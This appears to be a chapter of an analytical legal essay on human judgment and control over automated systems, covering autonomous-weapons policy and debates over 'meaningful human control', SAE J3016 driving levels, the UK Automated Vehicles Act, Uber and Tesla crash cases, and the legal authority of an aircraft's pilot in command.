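The legal dispute depends largely on how much can count as one attack. If everything the munition does in an hour is a single attack, the commander has planned and judged it. If every strike is a separate attack, somebody should judge each one, but nobody can after launch. No treaty specifies how much time or ground an attack may cover. A broad definition would let a commander "decide" a whole campaign with one order, but a very narrow one would be hard to reconcile with ordinary artillery fire.

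A more practical test would be whether the commander, if shown each target just before impact, would have approved nearly all of them. Testers could estimate this by running a weapon through realistic scenarios and asking experienced officers to review each target it chose. A high approval rate would support the claim that the commander decided on the targets by giving the order. It would not satisfy someone who believes that a person should consider every killing individually, however reliable the weapon is. They would still object that nobody thought about the crew of the tank in the valley.

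### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The group introduced it in 2013, in a critique of British policy on autonomous weapons, and called for such control over individual attacks. In a 2016 paper, it listed what this would require:

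- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings;
- timely human judgment and action, with the potential to intervene in time;
- a framework for holding people accountable.

Much of this list has a counterpart in the Pentagon's directive, which requires realistic testing, an interface that gives "transparent feedback on system status" and training in the weapon's limitations. The main difference is that Article 36 demands timely human judgment over individual attacks. Under the directive, an American commander may be able to exercise all the appropriate judgment before launch. Article 36 would also ask how much time passes between that judgment and the attack, and how much the weapon could do in that time.

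"Meaningful" is by itself no more exact than "appropriate". In a 2015 primer on the term, Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three elements: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and proper design, testing and training support effective control. Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the Center for a New American Security's introduction to *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), and Horowitz later oversaw the revision. They described the rival standard in terms that American policy could largely accept. The US government nonetheless avoided the phrase, in part because "control" suggests that somebody must be able to steer or stop the weapon throughout.

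*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the most developed account. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. For example, a man swinging a hammer has this kind of control if he would have put it down on seeing a child in the way. The paper extends the idea from one person to a whole system of people, machines and procedures, and sets two conditions for control.

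The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test this by asking whether the system would behave differently if a fact that ought to matter were changed. At the guard post, if a drone belongs to a surveyor, that is a strong reason not to shoot. If neither the software nor the soldier would distinguish that drone from a hostile one, the system does not track the reason, and the soldier's approval does not change that.

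The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. People usually judge drunk drivers in a similar way. The driver may have had no real control at the moment of the crash, but one can trace the crash to a decision the driver made earlier, knowing how drinking affects driving. Similarly, one might trace a machine's strike to a commander who launched the machine with a good understanding of how it selects targets.

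On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. The soldier with the red box is in the loop but has little meaningful control. A weapon that nobody supervises could in principle be under meaningful human control if it responded well to the right facts and somebody properly understood it. This account is closer to the American position than its shared vocabulary with Article 36 suggests.

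Their account is easier to apply to clear failures than to borderline cases. It does not specify how many relevant facts a system must respond to, or how reliably. People in the chain may also have conflicting reasons. A commander may want the bridge destroyed almost regardless of the consequences, while a lawyer may want to spare the houses next to it. A system that tracks the commander's reasons perfectly may ignore the lawyer's. Their account refers to relevant moral reasons, which helps, but somebody has to decide which reasons those are.

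Appointing an officer to be responsible for a weapon and giving them a short briefing does not satisfy the tracing condition unless the officer really understands the weapon. If its software is too complex for anyone to understand well enough, nobody has meaningful control and the army should not use it. This protects against the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they could not have managed.

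### One loitering munition under both standards

A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The Harpy, which attacks sources of radar emissions, is a good test of the standards because it responds to so few features of its surroundings. Suppose a commander sends one over a ten-by-ten-kilometre square of desert for two hours, and the crew cannot contact it after launch. Recent intelligence indicates that the area contains an enemy air-defence unit and no civilian radar.

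This would probably satisfy the American standard, provided that the weapon had passed its tests and reviews and the commander understood that it would attack any suitable emitter in the area. The commander would then have made an informed choice of weapon, place and time. It is less clear that this would satisfy Article 36's standard, because nobody can intervene for two hours. It would do so only if the whole flight counts as one attack.

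Tracking gives a less obvious result. The munition responds only to whether something emits like an enemy radar. In this desert, that signal closely matches the commander's reasons, since anything that emits is almost certainly a military radar with few civilians nearby. The system also includes the commander, who chose an empty area because the munition cannot recognise civilians. If the commander would have refused to launch it over a town, the system as a whole responds to the presence of civilians, at least until launch, so the match is not just a feature of the desert. Tracing is straightforward, as long as the commander understood all this.

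Suppose that half an hour after launch, an enemy crew drives its radar into the courtyard of an apartment block at the edge of the square and switches it on. The munition detects the same emissions and attacks. Under the American standard, the main question is what the commander should have foreseen. If the apartment block was on the map, the commander should perhaps have drawn a smaller square, shortened the flight or chosen another weapon. If the move was unforeseeable, the commander may have exercised appropriate judgment even though the attack killed the residents.

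On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, by contrast, nobody had meaningful control over this particular strike. The presence of the residents was an excellent reason not to attack, but it made no difference to what happened, so the system failed to track that reason, however careful the commander had been. The strike can still be traced to the commander, who knew that the munition would ignore buildings and may therefore be answerable for launching it.

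An army could add a camera and a radio link to the weapon, so that an operator could see the courtyard and call off the attack. This would help meet both standards if the operator had a clear picture and enough time. Alternatively, the army could add software that recognises apartment blocks and breaks off the attack by itself. That would clearly improve tracking, and it would help the weapon meet the American requirement that its design account for risks to "non-targets". But it would be unlikely to satisfy Article 36, because nobody would have a chance to judge the individual strike. People who agree that weapons need meaningful human control can therefore disagree about whether this software provides it.

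### The American revision of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, orders an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. It also requires the department to review the directive every year after that, which, as CSIS points out, puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. It is unclear whether the department met the September 3 deadline for the update, or what any new text requires. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the reasons, but it does not guarantee the public an explanation.

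The president's memorandum says the department should adopt AI deliberately and choose systems that "respect the chain of command". The update must also be consistent with a wider policy of speeding up the use of AI and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum emphasizes authority and performance, and does not use the phrase "human judgment". The omission does not require the department to drop that standard, and commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for keeping the use of AI within the law.

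The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. This definition identifies people who may give orders and presumably excludes machines from the chain. It is clearer than tracing because an inspector can look up who commanded a unit. It is also weaker because it sets no condition on what the people in the chain know, so a commander who has no idea how a munition picks its targets still belongs to it.

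The memorandum also protects the chain of command against suppliers, as well as against software. It requires the government to ensure that no commercial entity can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. By March, the Pentagon was already in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

"Controllability" is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. All AI that the national security agencies adopt must be controllable in this sense. Read strictly, the definition would exclude the Harpy without a radio link, since nobody can monitor or correct it in flight. A looser reading would allow it if the crew could study the results of each strike and reprogram the next munition. That reading fits the words "outcomes" and "as needed" fairly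 well, but it would not protect the residents of the apartment block. The definitions apply only to the memorandum, so the department can choose different ones for the directive.

The order worried some members of Congress. In a letter to the defense secretary on June 12, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from AI software's targeting recommendations, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He did not ask what "appropriate levels of human judgment" would mean. About a week later, Gallego told NOTUS that the secretary had not replied. Horowitz was less concerned about the revision because he trusted that the armed forces would want reliable weapons,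 but he thought Congress could usefully put the central role of humans into law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had attempted something like this on June 10, in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted its inclusion. The text would require the department to ensure that personnel actually "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive's main rule only requires designs that allow them to. It would also turn the directive's review process into law, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

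The committee did not define appropriate judgment, but it listed what a weapon would need to support such judgment. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, include some means of intervening or terminating, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

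The Arms Control Association describes the list as an effort to elaborate on the principle, while NOTUS complains that the bill falls short of detailing what human judgment would look like. Both are right, because the bill is quite specific about equipment but includes almost nothing about how much a person has to know or consider. At the guard post, it would presumably require a cancel function and a record of why the software labelled the drone hostile. Investigators could use that record to find out whether the soldier had anything to judge, which they could not learn from a log of 400 approvals. But the bill would not clearly prohibit the red box.

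The list's requirement that weapons "allow for supervision" is also hard to apply to weapons that fly beyond radio contact. If an operator must be able to supervise the weapon throughout an attack, the Harpy in the desert would be unlawful, as would many of the weapons that militaries want because the enemy jams their signals. If supervision must be possible only while there is a connection, the requirement does not apply once contact is lost, which is when it is most needed. The committee probably did not intend the strict reading, since it otherwise largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons.

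The draft is more definite on nuclear weapons and would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Trump's memorandum had rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, which had required keeping humans in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. The Senate draft would give a similar rule a firmer basis. But it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would do. A president could therefore decide to launch while choosing from a list of targets that software had drawn up.

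Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin also introduced bills on military AI, and the committee adopted substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The defence bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. LawAI, a legal research group, has since said that negotiations over the bill are under way. The bill's requirements will be binding only if both chambers agree on a text and it becomes law.

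### Context-appropriate involvement

Britain uses a different phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement. Its JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), turns that policy into instructions for the ministry and the armed forces. It requires major defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and calls on teams to assess ethical risks throughout the life of a system.

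"Involvement" is an even broader word than "judgment", since a person can be involved in an attack without judging anything. JSP 936 partly makes up for this by applying to AI across defence, not only to weapons. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover software that selects targets for a crew with an unguided gun. JSP 936 would cover the British equivalent of that software whether or not anyone called it a weapon.

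These differences can matter when allies fight together. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. A British officer might authorise an American munition for a target that an Australian analyst found, with each working under a different description of the required human role. In most cases all of the descriptions would probably permit the same attack, because they are so loose that it is hard to think of an attack that clearly satisfies the British phrase but fails the American one.

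Governments have tried to agree on common wording at the United Nations, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts in 2017. By 2025 the group was working from a draft known as the rolling text. The draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify and/or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks.

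The words "and/or" could make the UN draft's definition broader than the US one, under which an autonomous weapon has to both select and engage targets. The drones in Operation Spiderweb look semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's glossary, because operators chose the target groups. They might count as autonomous under the UN draft, because they could identify and engage aircraft by themselves. That would depend largely on whether the operators' earlier choice of target groups counts as intervention in the task of identifying a target.

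The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", an obvious compromise that combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' "control" and adds Britain's "context-appropriate". It suggested achieving this through limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. A commander sets the same limits when sending a munition over a valley for an hour. Under the draft, people could therefore exercise part of their control in advance, but the limits they set would be a matter of international concern.

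Forty-two states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and support grew before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough.

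The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays *Guardian* reporting, reports that an all-night session ended shortly before 5am on November 21. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The parties instead adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not create any legal obligations. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate for a binding agreement. The *Guardian* account attributes the failure to Russian objections, whereas Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States.

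The new mandate goes slightly further than the one from 2023. The group's task then was to formulate elements of an instrument, and it may now work on the instrument itself. But any of the 128 parties can still block a definition of the weapon or a requirement for human control, so the final wording may be at least as flexible as "appropriate".

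## Driver: who is driving an automated car

Traffic law has long assumed that one person steers the car, watches the road and is responsible for what happens. Driving automation can split up these jobs. A car may steer while its user watches the road, steer and monitor the road while the user looks elsewhere, or carry passengers with nobody in the front seats.

Regulators and manufacturers mostly describe these arrangements in the terms of J3016, a standard first published in 2014 by SAE International, an engineering association. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an anniversary report, recounts how a common terminology for engineers expanded to cover the human roles in automated driving. The current edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026), has new short descriptions of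 the levels, but there are still six levels, defined by the roles of the person and the machine.

### The driving task and its limits

The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. The 2021 edition of SAE International's J3016 lists steering, speed control, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes "strategic" choices about whether, when and where to travel. Someone who orders a driverless taxi to the airport has decided on the journey without doing any of the driving. Defenders of autonomous weapons locate much of a commander's judgment in a similar choice of place and time, which J3016 does not count as driving.

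The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

Fallback is the response required when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". At level 3, the system alerts the user with a "request to intervene" and should then be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds".

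Suppose a level 3 motorway system needs visible lane markings. It can handle a short stretch of worn paint by using a digital map and following the car ahead. If the markings disappear for longer, it issues a request to intervene. The software determines when the gap is too long, and therefore when the user has to act.

### Levels 0 to 5

The levels differ in who steers, who watches and who takes over.

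| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person and system, one task each | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System, in defined conditions | System | Person, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | System, in defined conditions | System | System |
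| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Cruise control that only holds a set speed is level 0, because it does not respond to traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car ahead, is level 1. Automatic emergency braking does not raise the level, because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

The most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the person in the driving seat is still the driver and must supervise throughout. At level 3, that person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise but must respond to a request to intervene. At levels 4 and 5, anyone in the car is a passenger while the system drives. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's taxis as the example of level 4.

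A higher level does not necessarily mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, but driving a level 3 car in mixed traffic and rain is a much harder task for an automated system. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. On one trip, a person might drive to the motorway at level 0, be a fallback-ready user in a traffic jam, and get out while a level 4 feature parks the car. The answer to who was driving may therefore change during the trip.

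### Roles without liability

J3016 assigns roles according to the manufacturer's design and instructions, regardless of what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver", and a level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user. Levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and no set of tests can conclusively establish a level. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also depends on intention but doesn't specify whose. Under J3016 it is the manufacturer's, since the manufacturer assigns the level.

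The SAE standard discourages the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but it gradually became a synonym for "automated". The word also doesn't show whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles, in which case SAE prefers "cooperative". In law, autonomy means self-government, but even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands. SAE has similar objections to "self-driving" and to "control", which has several technical and legal meanings.

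SAE calls the levels "technical rather than legal" and warns that "driver" and "operate" may have other meanings in law. In the 2026 edition, SAE adds that J3016 is not a safety standard. A lawyer can learn from J3016 what a person was supposed to be doing at the time of a crash, but legislation determines whether that person committed an offence or owes anyone money.

### The British Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is an unusually complete attempt to assign responsibility by role. It uses and defines the terms that SAE avoids. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment, not a person, is controlling it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". Control here means control of the vehicle's motion.

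The second condition excludes level 2 systems, which need a person to watch. It would also exclude a car whose supervisor sat in an office, watching a video feed and ready to brake. An employee who only responds to the car's occasional requests for help probably would not count as monitoring it in this sense.

A vehicle must pass the "self-driving test" to be authorised. Its maker must intend a feature to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally with that feature in particular places and circumstances. The authorisation specifies how people switch the feature on and off, and it lists those places and circumstances, much as a manufacturer defines an operational design domain.

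The Act then divides the old driver's responsibilities among three parties.

The **user-in-charge** is a person in the vehicle who is "in position to exercise control" but is not controlling it while an authorised feature of the right kind is on. They commit no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, including its use of signals and lights. For other purposes, the law still treats them as the driver. They must be fit and qualified to drive, stay awake, and see to insurance, seat belts and the condition of the vehicle. They can commit an offence by using the vehicle in a dangerous state, if a careful user would have seen the danger when switching the feature on.

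The Act gives the **authorised self-driving entity**, typically the manufacturer or software developer, general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity must be of good repute and in good financial standing. If the car commits a "traffic infraction", the government can penalise the entity or suspend the authorisation. To decide whether there was an infraction, officials ask whether a person in control of the car would have committed an offence, assuming that nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind.

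The **no-user-in-charge operator** is a licensed company that oversees journeys in which nobody on board needs to be ready to drive. It is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during these journeys. It is an offence to use a vehicle that nobody is in a position to control unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. If a vehicle used illegally in this way kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

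A nervous user who watches the road, ready to brake, still has the immunity. Their watching might mean that the car is not travelling "autonomously" in the strict sense, but the definition of user-in-charge requires only that the feature is on and the person is not controlling the car. A user who climbs into the back seat no longer fits that definition, and so seems to lose the immunity for anything the car does after that. They also keep a driver's legal duties until someone else takes charge or the feature goes off.

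Most of these rules are not yet in force. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the sections on authorisation, users-in-charge and operators had not taken effect by June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that the part on permits for passenger services took effect on May 15. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

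The government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. Its June 2026 consultation on a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that cars be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than that of the average driver. The draft does not cover handing control back to a person, which the government intends to address in other rules.

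### A handover, second by second

The Act calls a request to intervene a "transition demand" and the time allowed for a response the "transition period". The period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but the Act does not fix its length. The car must continue to drive safely and legally in the meantime, alert the user again when the time runs out, and respond safely if the user does nothing.

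Suppose these rules are in force and an authorised level 3 car on a motorway gives its user ten seconds to take over after a transition demand. The user is looking at the scenery when the car issues a demand because of roadworks ahead. The table lists five alternative crashes, timed from the demand.

| Time of crash | What happens | Who is driving under J3016 | Is the user immune under UK law? |
|---|---|---|---|
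| 3 seconds before | The car changes lanes into a motorcycle | The system | Yes |
| 4 seconds after | The car brakes too late for a van, and the user has not yet touched the controls | The system | Yes |
| 7 seconds after | The user takes the wheel at 6 seconds and hits a van that the car had been following too closely | The user | Yes, unless careless driving by the user after taking over also caused the crash |
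| 12 seconds after | The user does nothing, the car stops in its lane as its authorisation allows, and a lorry hits it | Unclear | No |
| 12 seconds after | The user does nothing, and the car swerves into a barrier while trying to stop | Unclear | Probably, if the swerve breached the duty to deal safely with an unresponsive user |

In the first two crashes, the car is driving, and the demand alone does not transfer responsibility. The user may take the full ten seconds.

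In the third case, J3016 and British law differ. The user became the driver at 6 seconds and, one second later, hit a van that the car had been following too closely. The Act extends the immunity to crashes that result from something the car did earlier, unless the user's driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the crash. This seems fair, since one second gives the user little chance to correct the car's following distance.

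J3016 is less clear about who is driving after ten seconds. According to its table of roles, a level 3 user becomes the driver when the system disengages. But it defines a driver as someone who performs at least part of the driving task or the fallback, and this user is doing neither. If the car brakes to a halt after the system disengages, the standard calls that a "failure mitigation strategy" of the vehicle, not a function of the driving system. One could say that the user is a driver who is neglecting the role, or that nobody is driving.

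British law settles the matter by removing the user's immunity, but this does not automatically make the user guilty of whatever the car does. The law treats the user like a driver who ignored a warning for twelve seconds, but does not attribute to the user any movements of the car that the user did not cause. A prosecutor would still have to prove an offence such as careless driving.

The exact timing matters because of the rules on proof. A user who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, normally, that the transition period had not ended. If they argue instead that the car failed to deal safely with their failure to respond, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. The outcome will often depend on the car's data, which the company that made the driving system may well hold.

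### Germany, the United Nations and California

Under a 2017 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act, someone who activates an automated function and uses it to control the car is still a driver, even when not steering by hand. Drivers may turn away from the traffic while the function is on, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must do so when the car signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the automated function can no longer cope.

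A 2021 amendment to German law allows cars with no driver to operate in approved areas under a "technical supervisor". The supervisor must be a natural person, who can deactivate the car and authorise manoeuvres from outside it but does not have to watch it continuously. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to permit it. The car must then check the manoeuvre and refuse to carry it out if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor's approval is therefore not final, unlike the soldier's decision on the software's recommendation at the guard post.

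Under J3016, this person would be a remote assistant. In one of the standard's examples, a level 4 car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. According to the standard, the system performs the whole driving task even while it receives this help. That is accurate for steering and braking, but the assistant made the important judgment, that the car could proceed. Under German law, there would be a named person to question if that judgment proved wrong.

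UN Regulation 157, which has applied since 2021, sets technical conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems. It originally covered motorway speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, which is the car's request that the driver take back control, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It usually waits at least ten seconds after the demand, but a severe failure can justify starting immediately. The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available, for example by monitoring eye or head movements. It leaves liability to national law.

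Broader rules are on the way. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems had received formal approval. The British consultation describes a related UN regulation, expected to come into force in early 2027 if adopted. It requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and also covers how the manufacturer manages safety. Like Regulation 157, it deals with approving the technology, so countries will still need their own rules on who is responsible for a crash.

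California's vehicle code defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. This definition did not help police much at the roadside. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Under a law that took effect on July 1, 2026, police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's motor vehicle department. Unlike an ordinary traffic ticket, the notice carries no fine, but the department can use it when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit. As in Britain, a company answers to a regulator for an act that would have put a human driver before a court.

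### Tempe and Key Largo

Two American cases show how courts have treated people who were supposed to be watching. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and intervene if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had the Volvo's own emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's system was driving, and it delayed hard braking by one second to reduce false alarms. The Board named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight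 of its safety drivers among the contributing factors.

A county attorney found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

J3016 fits this case awkwardly. If Uber was designing a level 4 system, the feature on the test car was already level 4, because under the standard a supervising test driver does not turn it into level 2. But the standard also defines anyone inside a level 4 car as a passenger while the system drives, and Vasquez was plainly there to supervise it. The British Act would have been clearer, because an experimental car without an authorisation has no user-in-charge, so its safety driver has no immunity.

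Some see Vasquez as an example of the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system that Uber had designed. This view has some merit, given how little Uber did to keep its safety drivers attentive. But Vasquez had accepted the job of watching the road and was not doing it, so the criminal charge was not arbitrary. It is more troubling that nobody at Uber faced prosecution for the choices that made a moment's inattention so dangerous.

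*Benavides v. Tesla* was a civil case, in which a jury could divide the blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

Autopilot was a level 2 feature, so McGee was the driver under J3016 throughout. He accepted responsibility, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive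 damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

The plaintiffs' argument about unsuitable roads exposes a gap in J3016's levels. Level 3 and 4 systems are designed to prevent use outside their limits, but at level 2 the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the feature on. Tesla could therefore follow the standard's division of roles and still, in the jury's view, sell a defective product. McGee decided to look away, but Tesla's design and marketing had made him more likely to do so and made the consequences worse.

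### The objection to level 3

Unlike Vasquez and McGee, a level 3 user has no duty to watch the road. A common objection is that the manufacturer tells people they can stop paying attention, and the law then holds them responsible for a moment they were told they need not watch for. They may have seconds to look up, work out what is wrong and act in a situation the software could not handle. A driver who had been watching would at least know where the other cars were.

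SAE's answer distinguishes monitoring from "receptivity". People can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without monitoring it, and a level 3 user likewise only has to notice an alert and respond to it. This is a coherent description of the role, but hearing a fire alarm is easier than driving safely through roadworks a few seconds later. The evidence on how long people need to understand a traffic situation again matters more here than the definition.

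The analogy also does not cover "evident" vehicle failures, which under J3016 a level 3 user should respond to even if the system issues no alert. SAE's example of a burst tyre is reasonable, since anyone would feel the car pull to one side. A broken suspension component might be harder to recognise for someone who has not been driving. German law imposes a similar duty to react to obvious circumstances, and a court will decide afterwards what was obvious.

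The objection has less force against the British Act. Under the Act, the user normally loses immunity only after the car has issued a proper demand to take control and the transition period has ended. If the software never detects the danger, it issues no demand and the user remains immune. The company is therefore responsible for undetected errors, which it can do something about, and the user is responsible mainly for ignoring a clear warning. Regulators will set the length of the transition period, and if it is unrealistically short, the objection would apply in full.

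A more radical reply is to require every car to reach a safe stop by itself, so that nobody has to take over in an emergency. The Act partly does this by requiring cars to deal safely with users who do not respond. A car that could always stop safely by itself would be level 4 under J3016, and the person in the driving seat would be a passenger, but under the Act that person could still be a user-in-charge, with ten seconds to respond before losing the immunity.

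## Pilot in command: final authority in automated aircraft

Responsibility for a level 3 car can pass to its user partway through a journey, so a court may have to establish who was driving at a particular second. Aviation law mostly avoids this problem by putting one person, the pilot in command, in charge of the flight, however much of the flying the autopilot does. An airliner can follow its route for hours and even land on autopilot, but its pilot in command is as responsible for it as if they had flown it by hand.

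### A decision-maker by appointment

The international rule comes from Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 civil aviation treaty. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. As reproduced in FFAC's *Internationale Regelungen für Kommandanten von Luftfahrzeugen* (2020), the annex defines the pilot in command as the pilot whom the operator (or the owner, in general aviation) designates "as being in command and charged with the safe conduct" of a flight. That pilot must ensure that the aircraft follows the rules of the air, "whether manipulating the controls or not", but may depart from them when absolutely necessary for safety. The online guide *Pilot in command (PIC)* quotes a further clause giving this pilot "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft".

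The US rule, in eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, similarly makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in that part of the regulations as far as needed to deal with it, but must explain why in writing if the FAA asks.

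The separate US definition of pilot in command, as quoted by AOPA, an American pilots' association, covers a person who has final authority and responsibility for the flight, holds the right qualifications, and "has been designated as pilot in command before or during the flight". The two American provisions are nearly circular, since one defines the pilot in command by final authority and the other gives that authority to the pilot in command. The designation requirement keeps them from being fully circular, but the American definition, unlike ICAO's, does not specify who designates the pilot. Airlines settle this before departure, but two friends who share the flying in a small plane may never discuss it. Speciale and Venhuizen's *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* notes that the US regulations often do not address significant questions.

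Suppose a captain is the pilot in command, the first officer chooses the autopilot's settings for the approach, and the autopilot moves the controls. The SAE standard for cars would assign roles according to who performs which task, but aviation law holds the captain responsible for the operation of the aircraft throughout. No transition period is therefore needed to transfer legal responsibility when the autopilot disconnects, although the crew may well need time to take over the controls.

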